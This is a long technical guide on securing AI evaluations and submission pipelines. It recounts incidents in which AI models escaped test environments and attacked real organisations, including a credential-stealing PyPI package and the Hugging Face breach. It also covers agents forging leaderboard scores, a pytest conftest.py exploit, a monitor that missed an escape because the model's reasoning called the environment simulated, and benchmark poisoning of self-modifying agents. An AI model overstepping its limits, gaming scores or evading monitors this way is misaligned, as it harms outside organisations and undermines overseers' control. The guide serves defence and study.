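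A spending limit reduces the loss from a stolen API key but doesn't prevent the theft. To prevent it, the operator can run a relay, a small server on another machine that adds the real key to each request and forwards the request to the model provider. The evaluation's code can still spend money through the relay, but it has no access to the key. This also works for agents inside a container, which then need network access only to the relay.

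The relay must not accept a key that arrives with a request, because malicious code could use an attacker's key to upload data to the attacker's account with the same provider. It should also refuse requests that turn on the provider's web search. That search runs on the provider's computers, so closing the operator's network does not stop it.

### Anthropic's evaluations on the open internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had given them capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a simulated network to find hidden text. Irregular, an outside company, had built the environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but the two companies had misunderstood each other and access was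 open. Neither company noticed until Anthropic reviewed its records in July.

In one exercise, the model Mythos 5 found the fictional company's setup instructions for new developers, which included installing a Python package from PyPI that did not exist. The model reasoned that if it published a package under that name, the company's systems would install it. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and looked for a phone number to get one, but could not find the money to pay for the number. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked, and uploaded a package that collected credentials. Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, reports that Boyd, a member of an online chat group, identified the package as `mlflow-ui`, a name that resembles that of the machine-learning tool MLflow.

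Fifteen real systems installed and ran the package. One was a security company's scanner, which installs packages from PyPI to check them for malware. The package sent the scanner's credentials to the model, which used them to get into more of the company's systems. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour.

In another exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the third exercise, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by July 30 had not noticed the attacks.

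Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) corrected parts of this account:

| | July 30 | September 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 3 | 4 |
| Runs involved | 6 | 7 |
| Records searched | 141,006 evaluation runs | about 481 million transcripts of many kinds |
| Earliest incident | April 2026 | January 2026 |
| Systems that ran the package | 15 | 15, all believed to be security vendors' scanners |
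| Time on PyPI | roughly one hour | removed within an hour |
| Explanation | mainly an operational failure | an open network, and models that reasoned badly and acted recklessly |

The first search missed a group of transcripts from environments with internet access, including the fourth incident. The figures for the package remain accurate, but the damage from it now looks narrower because the scanners were meant to install suspicious software. The explanation changed the most. In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had believed they were in a simulation. For the later assessment, it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each command from the run, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems, while the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions during the run.

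Both accounts come from Anthropic. METR, an independent evaluation group, has agreed to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. It doesn't appear to have published any findings yet.

Neither account suggests that the task's author meant harm. Anthropic isn't sure whether publishing the missing package was the intended solution, but in a closed environment the instructions would have been harmless either way. With the network open, anyone could have registered the package's name, including an attacker targeting the machines of people running the benchmark. Reviewers should check whether the packages, companies and websites in a task's text exist. Authors can avoid the problem by using reserved web addresses, such as those ending in `.test` or `.invalid`, and serving packages from a private index inside the environment.

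The scanner case shows most clearly that installing a package means running its code. The scanner's owner expected malware and, according to Anthropic, probably ran the installs in a sandbox, but the sandbox contained credentials that worked elsewhere. A benchmark operator's build machine is exposed in the same way if it has a cloud login.

Every machine in a task needs testing, because a test from the model's own container might not have revealed the open network. Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials it found during the exercise, and Anthropic's July account describes live internet access on machines that the models reached as part of the evaluation.

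In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to run cyber evaluations, by default, in a hardened sandbox. The sandbox's only outside connection should be to the model's API, and the keys should be kept outside it. They should verify this before each evaluation, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the task has a solution. Prompts should state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims that may turn out to be false.

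Better prompts help, but the September experiments suggest that operators can't rely on them much. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder to stay within the task's scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. An instruction at the start of a fresh run might work better, since the model in these replays had already left the task's scope, but a closed network blocks outside access whether or not the model follows instructions.

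Operators sometimes allow internet access to make a test more realistic. AISI did so when it tested Mythos 5, as was then its standard practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer enables internet access as standard. An evaluation that needs internet access also needs a monitor that can stop the run immediately, because network isolation is no longer there to limit the damage.

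### Signs of failure

Logs are most useful when the operator knows what a normal build looks like. On a disposable Linux machine, this command records the network connections, programs and files that an install uses:

```
strace -f -e trace=connect,execve,openat -o build.log \
    python -m pip install --no-deps --no-build-isolation -e .
grep -E 'AF_INET|\.ssh|\.aws|\.env|\.netrc|\.pypirc' build.log
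```

**Outbound connections** appear in the first log as lines with `connect` and `AF_INET`. The build above already has all its packages, so it doesn't need to make any. The firewall should log refused connections as well as successful ones, since a refused connection to an unknown address during `setup.py` is a good reason to stop and read the code.

**Unexpected processes** appear as `execve` lines. Compilers and Git are normal in many builds, but a download program, a command that schedules future jobs, or a process that keeps running after the build needs an explanation. It may be innocent. Harbor, for instance, sends usage statistics through a separate process that starts after a command ends, and setting `HARBOR_TELEMETRY=off` removes this from the log.

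**Reads of credential files** are the strongest sign of the three, because a build machine shouldn't have any such files. The operator can add a decoy, such as an `.aws/credentials` file with fake contents. Hardly any legitimate installation has a reason to open it, though a cloud library might if a test imports that library.

Malicious code can detect `strace` and avoid doing anything harmful while being traced, and code with administrator rights can alter logs on its own machine. The firewall's log is harder to tamper with because it is stored elsewhere, and it doesn't depend on what a model writes about its own actions. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

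If any of these signs appears, the operator should disconnect the machine from the network and revoke every key that was on it before investigating. A copy of the disk is worth keeping, because the malicious code may delete itself.

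## Running what participants submit

An operator who downloads a benchmark chooses whose code to run, whereas operators of leaderboards and hosting platforms agree in advance to process patches, agents, models or datasets from strangers. A submission can damage the operator's systems, or it can receive a forged score that misleads everyone who relies on the ranking. These harms need separate defences because isolating a submission in a container doesn't by itself prevent score forgery, and secure scoring doesn't by itself keep the submission away from the operator's cloud keys.

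### False scores on a real leaderboard

Terminal-Bench has published a list of cheating cases from its leaderboard. OpenBlock's agent OB-1 changed the tasks' time limits, and OpenBlock said it hadn't known this was cheating. OB-1 also carried encrypted solutions inside its program file, for which OpenBlock later apologised. QuantFlow's agent Pilot copied each task's tests into the environment during setup, which QuantFlow said was an accident. Terminal-Bench removed both agents from the leaderboard. ForgeCode's agent several times downloaded a solution from the internet and put it in its own instruction file. Terminal-Bench rescored those runs.

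An honest submitter can also send in a patch that cheats if a model wrote it. According to Wang and colleagues, METR found in 2025 that two models cheated in over 30% of evaluation runs without anyone asking them to.

### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues presented BenchJack, a program that looks for such openings before anyone submits. It directs a coding agent (Claude Code in their experiments) to map how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, search the code for eight classes of flaw, then write an exploit and run it to see what score it gets. The exploit has to start the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions that a model would have during a real run.

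The ten benchmarks contain 8,614 tasks in total. On nine of them, the exploits got near-perfect scores without solving a single task. On AgentBench, which mixes several kinds of task, the exploit scored below 90%, although it worked on every task in the database section. BenchJack had access to the benchmarks' source code when it prepared these exploits, so the results show what a well-informed cheat could achieve but do not establish how many existing scores are false.

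BenchJack also reported 219 separate flaws. This number is less certain than the scores, because running an exploit proves that it works, while an agent found many of the flaws by reading code. Most of the flaws affect either one task or every task in a benchmark, and a single flaw that affects every task can be enough to forge the whole result.

| Class of flaw | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
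| failed isolation | SWE-bench Verified runs the patch and the tests in one container | score where the submission can't change the scorer |
| answers within reach | NetArena's public repository contains 5,000 questions with their answers | keep answers out of the agent's environment |
| submitted text run as code | AgentBench's scorer executes some answers as Python | parse answers as data |
| instructions to a model that judges | WebArena puts the answer into the judge's prompt without marking where it begins | mark the answer's limits and add rule-based checks |
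| weak text matching | on many WebArena tasks, one long list of numbers and words contains the right answer | require the exact answer |
| gaps in the scoring logic | MLE-bench doesn't count a crash during scoring as a failure | count crashes as failures |
| trust in altered output | FrontierSWE reads the score from a file that the agent could have written | compute the score elsewhere |
| excessive permissions | AgentBench gives a container control of the host's Docker | grant only what the task needs |

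The classes overlap. The paper uses the SWE-bench flaw as its example of failed isolation, but classifies it as trust in altered output in its list of each benchmark's main flaw.

Wang and colleagues turned the eight classes into a checklist of 30 questions for benchmark designers. One of its easiest tests is to run an agent that gives only empty answers. If the agent scores above zero on any task, the scoring has a fault.

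### Why SWE-bench accepted altered results

SWE-bench's harness applies each patch in a fresh container, restores the test files that the benchmark lists for the task, and then runs the tests. It leaves any other file the patch added in place.

Many of the projects use pytest, a test program that automatically loads any settings file named `conftest.py` in the project. Wang and colleagues showed that a nine-line `conftest.py` at the top of the repository can change every test's result to "passed" before pytest reports it. The harness compares the log with the exit status, but this doesn't detect the change because pytest derives both from the same altered results.

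Django has its own test runner, so this file would not affect the Django task. A Django patch could still change how the tests run, because much of the code that runs them is part of Django itself, in the folder `django/test`.

Since a fresh container doesn't remove files that arrive with the patch, the operator also has to restore everything outside the allowed change. For a Django task that has nothing to do with testing, these commands do that in a clean checkout:

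```
git apply --numstat --summary submission.patch
git apply --exclude='django/test/*' --include='django/*' submission.patch
```

The first command lists the files the patch would change, without applying it. The second applies only the changes to Django's package, excluding its testing code. A correct fix may occasionally need to change a file outside the allowed folder, such as `setup.py`, so the operator should check the list before counting a failed test against the model.

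This filter makes cheating harder but doesn't rule it out. The tests load the patched code into their own Python process, where it can alter the test program in memory. A result is reliable only if it is determined by a program that the submission can't alter. When a task asks for a complete program, the operator can run that program in one container and have a checker on another machine compare its output with the expected answer. SWE-bench's tests call a library's internal functions directly, so separating them from the submission this way would mean rewriting the tests.

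When scoring submitted patches, an operator can add a few tests that must fail. If one of them passes, something has altered the results. These tests should look like ordinary ones and have different names in each run, because a participant could otherwise write a patch that leaves them failing. This check would still miss a patch that forges results only for the tests that count toward the score, so high-ranking patches are worth reading.

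Wang and colleagues found this separation hard to add later when they tried to repair the benchmarks. They had a coding agent fix each benchmark against the exploit BenchJack had found, then ran BenchJack again. The fixes stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones, and the share of hackable tasks fell by more than half in only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable. Wang and colleagues attribute this to designs in which the agent and the scorer share an environment, a flaw that code changes alone can't correct.

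On the other four benchmarks (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro), three rounds of attack and repair cut the share of hackable tasks to below 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Wang and colleagues had picked these four because they responded well to the first repair, so other benchmarks would probably do worse. A share of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploit.

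AgentBench executes some submitted answers as code in a container that runs as root and has access to the host's Docker socket, which its tasks don't need. A submitted answer could therefore forge the score and then take control of the operator's machine.

### How a dataset got into Hugging Face's systems

Hugging Face's servers process the datasets that users upload. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment broke into Hugging Face through this dataset processing. Hugging Face believes the models were looking for the solutions to ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was running.

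Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew whose agent had attacked it. The disclosure describes a malicious dataset that used two methods to run code on a processing worker, a container that handles queued jobs. Hugging Face's later and more detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), corrects this. One of the two methods only read files, according to the account's summary, which is reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

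The models had two ways to exploit a loader that followed a configuration supplied with the dataset. The first used HDF5, a file format for large collections of numbers, which lets a file refer to data stored in another file. The models uploaded a dataset that pointed to files on the worker, and the loader returned their contents, including the worker's source code and its environment variables, which held passwords and access tokens. The second used templates, which are texts with placeholders for a program to fill in. The loader evaluated expressions in these templates, so the models could insert code and have the worker run it.

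The loader restricted which web addresses a dataset could refer to. Elastic, a security company that analysed both accounts, notes that this had stopped earlier attempts to reach the cloud provider's internal address for credentials. The restriction didn't apply to local files.

After running code on one worker, the models gained control of the machine beneath the container, collected cloud credentials, and moved into several internal clusters (groups of machines that work together). The damage would have been limited if the worker had held nothing of value. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a summary of the technical timeline, reports that a single shared credential gave administrator rights on multiple clusters. Another stolen credential allowed changes to the company's internal code repositories, though no malicious change got through.

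The damage to customers was small compared with this access. Hugging Face found that the models had opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to the benchmark, and had read some records of search queries. It found no tampering with public models or datasets. These findings are based on about 17,600 actions that the company reconstructed from logs, so they can't cover anything the logs didn't record.

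The models launched the attack from another service that ran submissions. An unknown user of the cloud provider Modal had set up a public address that accepted C code and ran it against test programs, according to ZenML. Submissions could get administrator rights in the service's sandbox and connect to the internet. Operators who don't confine submissions can therefore endanger other organisations as well as themselves.

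Most of the models' actions achieved nothing, and the weaknesses they eventually used were familiar. Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". Operators of an upload service can no longer assume that an attacker will give up after a few dozen failed attempts.

Hugging Face has since stopped evaluating templates, blocked its containers from reaching the cloud provider's credential address, and given each cluster its own credentials.

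### Loaders that run code

Dataset loaders used to run submitted code by design. Research data comes in many formats, so Hugging Face's `datasets` library let authors upload a Python script that downloaded their files and converted them to a standard table. Calling `load_dataset` ran the script on the user's machine. Hugging Face also ran these scripts on its own servers to show dataset previews, but stopped because people were abusing this, according to a reply in the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*.

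In 2024, the library stopped running scripts unless the user passed `trust_remote_code=True`. Version 4.0, released in July 2025, dropped support for both the scripts and the option, which broke some existing benchmarks. NelsonGc reported in *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError* that GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, no longer loaded, and the person who replied had no time to convert it. Installing an older version fixes the error but allows the script to run again. It is safer to run the script once in a disposable container, save the result as Parquet (a table format that contains no code), and use that file from then on.

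The July 2026 breach happened a year after version 4.0 removed the scripts. Removing them closed the most obvious route of attack, but Hugging Face's worker still interpreted configurations that strangers had written.

A model on Hugging Face consists of its weights, which are large arrays of numbers, and a configuration file, and it may also need its own Python code if its design is new. Authors used to save weights mostly as pickles, which can execute code when loaded. The newer safetensors format holds only arrays and a short description of them. The Transformers library, which loads many of these models, still supports custom Python code but is meant to run it only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`.

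That refusal has failed at least twice in 2026. MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), the official entry for CVE-2026-4372, describes a field in a model's `config.json` that could point to another repository. When a user loaded the model in the standard way, Transformers silently downloaded Python code from that repository and ran it with the user's full permissions. The flaw affects every version before 5.3.0 and has a severity score of 7.8 out of 10. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation when it assessed the flaw in late May.

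Pinning the model's commit would not have been enough, because the repository named in `config.json` can change at any time.

OSV's *Policy Bypass in LightGlue Nested Config Resolution in huggingface/transformers* (2026) describes a related flaw in version 5.2.0 of transformers. For LightGlue models, a setting in the submitted configuration overrode the user's `trust_remote_code=False`.

Operators should keep that setting and update the library, but also load submitted models in a container as if the setting didn't exist. A quick search shows which configurations need reading first:

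```
grep -rnE --include='*.json' \
  'auto_map|trust_remote_code|_attn_implementation_internal' MODEL_FOLDER
```

`auto_map` is the normal way for a model to name its custom code, so a match can be innocent.

### An intake procedure

1. Accept only formats that can't carry code or refer to other files. Answers can arrive as JSON, tables as CSV or Parquet, and weights as safetensors. Refuse pickles and templates. HDF5 needs particular care, since the file that exposed Hugging Face's secrets contained no code at all. The program that reads a submission should check it against a fixed list of expected fields and reject anything else. Patches and agents are code by nature, so for them the operator has to rely on the remaining steps.

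2. Use a new worker for each submission and delete it afterwards. In AgentBench, code in one submitted answer could replace the function that compares answers, so every later answer would pass too. A worker that handles only one submission can't pass such a change on to the next participant. An agent from a stranger warrants a virtual machine, with a network connection only to the model. The address that accepts submissions should require a login, so that the operator can trace and block abuse.

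3. Keep shared credentials off the worker. A separate machine can copy the submission in and the results out, so that the worker needs no login to the storage or the database. If it does need a token, the token should work for one submission only and expire soon afterwards. The firewall should block the cloud provider's internal credential address. Rapid7, another security company, also recommends separating workers from the systems around them, so that an attacker who takes over one can't reach the rest.

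4. Watch the workers, and make sure that alarms reach a person. Elastic suggests looking for a data-processing program that unexpectedly starts a shell or a download tool. This signal is more useful for datasets than for agents, which start shells all the time. Hugging Face's monitoring did detect the attack, but according to ZenML it misjudged the severity and didn't alert the staff on call.

5. Re-run a random sample of tasks independently, using the published harness commit and image digests. If 10% of a submission's results are false, a sample of 20 tasks will include at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A sample of 30 raises this to 96%. Agents don't behave identically each time, so a single task that passed before and now fails proves little, and the operator should repeat each sampled task several times.

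Re-running the agent would expose changed time limits or invented results, but an agent with stored solutions would pass again. To catch stored solutions, the operator needs some unpublished tasks, or altered versions of the public ones with different file names and numbers. If the agent scores much lower on those tasks, the operator has good reason to ask for its source code.

6. Publish the logs, including each patch, the agent's commands, the test output, and the versions of the harness and images. Outsiders can then notice an agent that downloads the answer, as ForgeCode's did. The operator has to remove any keys first, and may have to hold back logs that reveal the answers to tasks still in use. Terminal-Bench's current leaderboard has a filter that shows only verified entries. A label like this is most useful if the operator also states what the verification included, since checking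 a log and re-running the agent catch different kinds of cheating.

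## Benchmarks that teach an agent to write unsafe code

Even if every file is the one the operator meant to run and nothing leaves the container, a benchmark can do harm if its tests reward unsafe coding habits and someone later uses the results to improve an agent. The risk is mainly to people who build agents that rewrite themselves and people who train models on benchmark tasks. Operators who only measure a finished model face little risk.

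In June 2026, the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* listed "curriculum poisoning" among the threats to self-improving agents. That September, Roesner and Kohno tested the idea from start to finish on coding agents in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*.

### The attacker and the three agents

The attacker in these experiments controls only the benchmark, including its tests and scoring. The agent starts out clean, and the attacker can't change its code or the model it uses. An attacker might publish a new benchmark and wait for someone to adopt it, or distribute an altered copy of a well-known one. The attack succeeds if later versions of the agent write a particular security flaw into ordinary code unrelated to the benchmark.

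A self-modifying agent attempts the tasks, reads records of its failures, and changes its own instructions or tools before the next round, or generation. The model's weights stay the same. Roesner and Kohno used three research systems of this kind. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) writes itself new tools and mostly builds on its highest-scoring versions. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) adds written directives to its coding agent's prompt after a committee of three model-based reviewers has looked at each change. In Hyperagents, a successor to the DGM, one agent edits the instructions of another, which does the tasks.

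### Servers that only unsafe code can reach

When a program opens an HTTPS address, it normally checks the server's certificate, which shows that the server belongs to the site it claims to be. Without this check, someone on the network can impersonate the site and read or alter the traffic. In Python the difference is one argument:

```python
# checks the certificate
urllib.request.urlopen(url)

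# accepts any certificate
urllib.request.urlopen(url, context=ssl._create_unverified_context())
```

The poisoned benchmark, CertCheck, has five tasks in which the agent must write a function to fetch a web page. The test servers use self-signed certificates, which no recognised authority has issued, so a solution passes only if it turns off certificate verification. The scoring doesn't check for disabled verification, and the task text doesn't mention self-signed certificates. Test servers often use such certificates, so an honest author could write the same tasks by accident. A clean control set is identical except that its servers have trusted certificates.

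After several generations, each resulting agent solved 10 held-out tasks three times. These tasks involved ordinary public addresses with valid certificates and required neither version of the code. The table shows how many of each agent's 30 solutions switched verification off.

| Agent | Model | Generations | Poisoned runs | Clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, with a changed prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 12 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
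| DGM, with a changed prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 12 | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| DGM, with a changed prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 0 and 0 | none |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 4 | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 30 (one run) | none |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |

Seven of the 11 poisoned runs produced an agent that wrote the flaw in all 30 of its solutions, and the other four produced agents that never wrote it. All the solutions in a run come from one agent, so the number of runs is a better guide to the attack's reliability than the number of solutions, and 11 runs is a small sample. The contrast with the eight clean runs still makes it very likely that the certificates caused the difference.

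The agents also applied their new rules more widely than the wording required. In the SICA run with Sonnet 4.5, the directive was to provide a way to disable verification "when needed", but the agent disabled it on every held-out task. Roesner and Kohno then tested the agents on five tasks in which fetching a page was incidental, such as looking up a city's coordinates. The original agents never wrote the flaw. The contaminated agents wrote it in 13 to 15 of 15 solutions when the text mentioned HTTPS, and in 10 to 15 when HTTPS appeared only in the address.

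SICA's review committee didn't stop the change. In the Qwen runs, all three reviewers endorsed disabling verification, and their objections were about complexity and testing. In the Sonnet run, the agent called the directive a "security anti-pattern" and proposed softening it, but the committee only asked for simpler guidance, and the directive stayed in place.

### Where the attack failed

The DGM rows show an attack on a DGM with a modified prompt, not on the DGM as its developers released it. The original prompt calls for general improvements and discourages tools made for one kind of task, and in early experiments the DGM never produced a tool that writes unsafe code. Roesner and Kohno removed those instructions and added encouragement to build tools that generate reusable code. An attacker who controls only the benchmark couldn't make these changes to the prompt.

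Even then, two of the three models resisted. With gpt-oss-120b, one run produced a tool that disabled verification by default, but the agent never used it. Sonnet 4.5 wrote tools that were safe by default, but it wrote unsafe code in SICA and Hyperagents, so the design of the agent matters as well as the model. The experiments did not test the attack on any Claude model newer than Sonnet 4.5, which was a leading model in late 2025.

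Most of the other flaws didn't spread. In early checks on the DGM, missing access controls, unsafe evaluation of formulas and unchecked web redirects didn't spread because either the original agent already wrote the flaw on clean tasks or the DGM proposed safe tools. A fourth benchmark was designed to teach a backdoor, a hidden branch that returns every record in a database when a request contains a certain keyword. When the tests merely permitted the backdoor, no agent wrote it on held-out tasks. When the tests required it, one of two DGM runs with Qwen produced it in 12 of 30 solutions, and the other produced it in none. SICA, Hyperagents and the DGM with gpt-oss-120b didn't learn the backdoor.

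From these results, Roesner and Kohno drew a list of conditions that were sufficient for the attack, though perhaps not all necessary:

- the tests force or reward the flaw, and their error messages let the agent work out what is missing;
- the flaw doesn't break anything on ordinary tasks;
- the tasks give few clues about when the unsafe version is appropriate, so the agent adopts it generally;
- the model already knows the unsafe version as a common piece of code;
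- the model writes the safe version by default, and so fails at first and has a reason to change.

The prompts also contributed, because the improvement prompts of SICA and Hyperagents didn't discourage changes specific to the benchmark, and none of the three systems' prompts mentioned security.

The list had some predictive value, since two further benchmarks based on it worked at least partly on all three agents, with one run each. The first involved JSON Web Tokens, signed pieces of data that websites often use to recognise logged-in users. Contaminated agents skipped the signature check, which lets anyone forge a token, in 43 of 48 solutions on the changed DGM, 15 on SICA and 35 on Hyperagents. The second involved YAML, a format for settings files. In all 30 solutions, the DGM used a loader that can run code hidden in the file. SICA used a less dangerous loader, but still a riskier one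 than the tasks needed, in 9 solutions, and Hyperagents did so in 23.

### Further evolution and other defences

Removing the poisoned benchmark didn't stop the agents from writing unsafe code. Roesner and Kohno let one contaminated version of each agent evolve for another four to about ten generations on four different sets of tasks. The table gives the number of unsafe solutions out of 30 afterwards.

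| Further evolution on | DGM | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| the poisoned tasks | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| the clean control tasks | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| CWEval, a general security benchmark, plus one certificate task | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| tasks designed to penalise this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean tasks failed because code that accepts any certificate also accepts a valid one, so the contaminated agents could pass without changing. The certificate task added to CWEval didn't mention HTTPS, and the agents often solved it safely while still writing the flaw elsewhere. Only tasks written with knowledge of the poison had much effect. Only Hyperagents deleted the directive completely, while SICA made it conditional and the DGM added a safe tool beside the unsafe one.

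Two other defences gave mixed results. Function names that hinted at security, such as `authenticate_user`, made every agent check token signatures, but a contaminated Hyperagents agent still disabled certificate checks in a function called `secure_fetch`. Adding a security reviewer with a veto to SICA's committee worked in the second generation but not the first. In the first, the reviewer approved the change because strict verification would fail the tests, and half the held-out solutions were unsafe. In the second, it insisted on trying verification first, and all the held-out solutions were safe. A program that rejects any change containing known unsafe code would avoid the first reviewer's mistake without relying on a model's judgement, but only for flaws it can recognise.

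### Thompson's compiler

The paper's title refers to Ken Thompson's 1984 Turing Award lecture. A compiler turns source code into a program a computer can run, and developers normally compile each new version of a compiler with the previous one. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden additions. One inserts a backdoor whenever the compiler compiles the login program. The other recognises the compiler's own source code and inserts both additions into the new compiler. The attacker can then delete them from the source, and anyone who compiles the clean source with the compromised compiler still gets a compromised compiler. Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they didn't totally create themselves.

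Self-modifying agents depend on their predecessors in the same way, and removing the original cause doesn't remove the effect. The comparison is weaker in other respects. Thompson's attacker alters the compiler itself, and the attack works every time, whereas the effect of a poisoned benchmark depends on choices the agent and model make. Thompson's backdoor also reinserts itself, while a directive in a prompt persists because nothing in the later tasks penalises it. Most usefully for a defender, anyone who opens the contaminated Hyperagents prompt can find the instruction to disable certificate checks, whereas inspecting the source can't reveal Thompson's backdoor.

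### From research agents to training sets

Roesner and Kohno know of no production code written by the three systems. Their benchmarks also contained only poisoned tasks, and they left open whether a few such tasks in a large set would work.

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, give a partial answer for agents that write their own skills from experience. They added 20 poisoned tasks to sets of 40 or 50, so that about 30% of the tasks were poisoned. Agents using Kimi-K2.5 then produced the attacker's chosen output in an average of 79.6% of later tasks that contained a trigger. However, 30% is a large share, and the agents learned to produce extra output, not unsafe code. Each poisoned task also carried the same added instruction, so a reviewer who counts repeated text should be able to find it.

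The larger question is how training on such tasks affects a model. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for Epoch AI's newsletter, report that AI developers use the same tasks for reinforcement learning, benchmarking and fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. Tasks typically cost $200 to $2,000 each, and many come from outside companies. The buyers' main worry was that models would cheat the scoring, and the article reports no concerns about malicious suppliers. However, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) names contractors as a possible route for an attacker.

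As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have shown that training on poisoned coding tasks makes a model write vulnerable code on neutral tasks. The most direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one on tasks like CertCheck and one on the clean version, and give both the same held-out tasks. Developers who buy tasks could also compare how often their models write unsafe code before and after training on each purchase.

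Three related experiments make the danger plausible:

- Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, added 200 poisoned tasks to reinforcement learning sets of 8,000 to 13,000 without altering the scoring program. For a small Qwen model trained on coding problems, harmful answers to requests with a trigger rose from 13.9% to 64.3%. The model learned to ignore its safety training, which is a different failure from writing vulnerable code.
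- Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, did measure unsafe code. It rose from 6% to 72% on held-out prompts for Qwen3-8B, against 2% for an unpoisoned control. But the reinforcement learning tasks were clean. The attacker had poisoned an earlier training stage and ran a server that the model consulted for answers. A version that promoted a brand failed on Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused to copy the advertisement.
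- Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, planted instructions in web pages and tools that an agent used while generating training examples. Models fine-tuned on those examples could leak confidential data when they saw a trigger. Across the paper's attacks, a small number of poisoned examples was enough for over 80% success, and four guardrail models failed to prevent it.

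Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes shows. Before any evolution, the DGM agent disabled verification in 4 of 10 attempts at the poisoned certificate tasks, so training could have reinforced that behaviour. Other tasks in a large set wouldn't necessarily correct the habit, for the same reason that the clean tasks didn't. This is a reason to run the experiment and check purchased tasks, but it isn't evidence that any released model has the problem.

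### Checking what the tests teach

Reading a benchmark for malicious code won't reveal this problem, because a test server with a self-signed certificate looks normal. The reviewer has to check what each test forces a solution to do, most directly by submitting a careful solution and seeing whether it passes. Ghosh, whose company licenses training tasks, proposes a similar rule for scoring programs in *Signed RL Environments* (2026): before release, honest solutions must score 1 and scripted cheats must score 0. If the reviewer treats insecure code as a cheat, CertCheck fails both halves of the rule, because the safe solution scores 0 and the unsafe one scores 1. The clean version fails the second half, because unsafe code passes there too.

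The check is worthwhile even if the author is trustworthy. Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, describes faulty training environments that teach bad habits by accident. In one example, the reward depends only on whether tests pass, so a coding agent learns to hard-code the expected outputs.

A search can find tasks that deserve a closer look, both in the benchmark's reference solutions and in the prompts and tools of an agent that has evolved on it:

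```
grep -rnE 'CERT_NONE|_create_unverified_context|verify=False|verify_signature|unsafe_load' \
  BENCHMARK_FOLDER AGENT_FOLDER
```

Matches can be legitimate, and the search can't detect a flaw that consists of leaving something out, such as a missing access check.

If a task forces unusual behaviour, the operator can make a clean variant that changes only the suspicious condition, here the certificate, and let a second copy of the agent evolve on it. If the two agents then behave differently on the same held-out tasks, that suggests the condition is the cause. Since runs vary, each version of the task needs at least two runs. If evolving a second agent takes too many resources, the operator can compare the evolved agent with the original, unevolved one, although this can't separate the effect of the poison from the effect of evolution in general.

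The final check is to give the resulting agent neutral tasks from outside the benchmark and examine the code it writes. The tasks should cover common operations where security matters, such as fetching pages, reading settings files and checking logins. Their wording should vary, because small cues changed the results in these experiments. Running the code is a better test than searching it. For example, a safe page-fetching function should refuse to connect to a local server with a self-signed certificate.

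Neutral tasks won't reveal behaviour that needs a trigger, as in the experiments with skills. If an agent rewrites its own prompts and tools, the operator can also read the changes between generations and keep every generation so they can return to the last clean one. A model's weights contain no readable instructions like these, so developers who train on purchased tasks depend more on checking the tasks before training.
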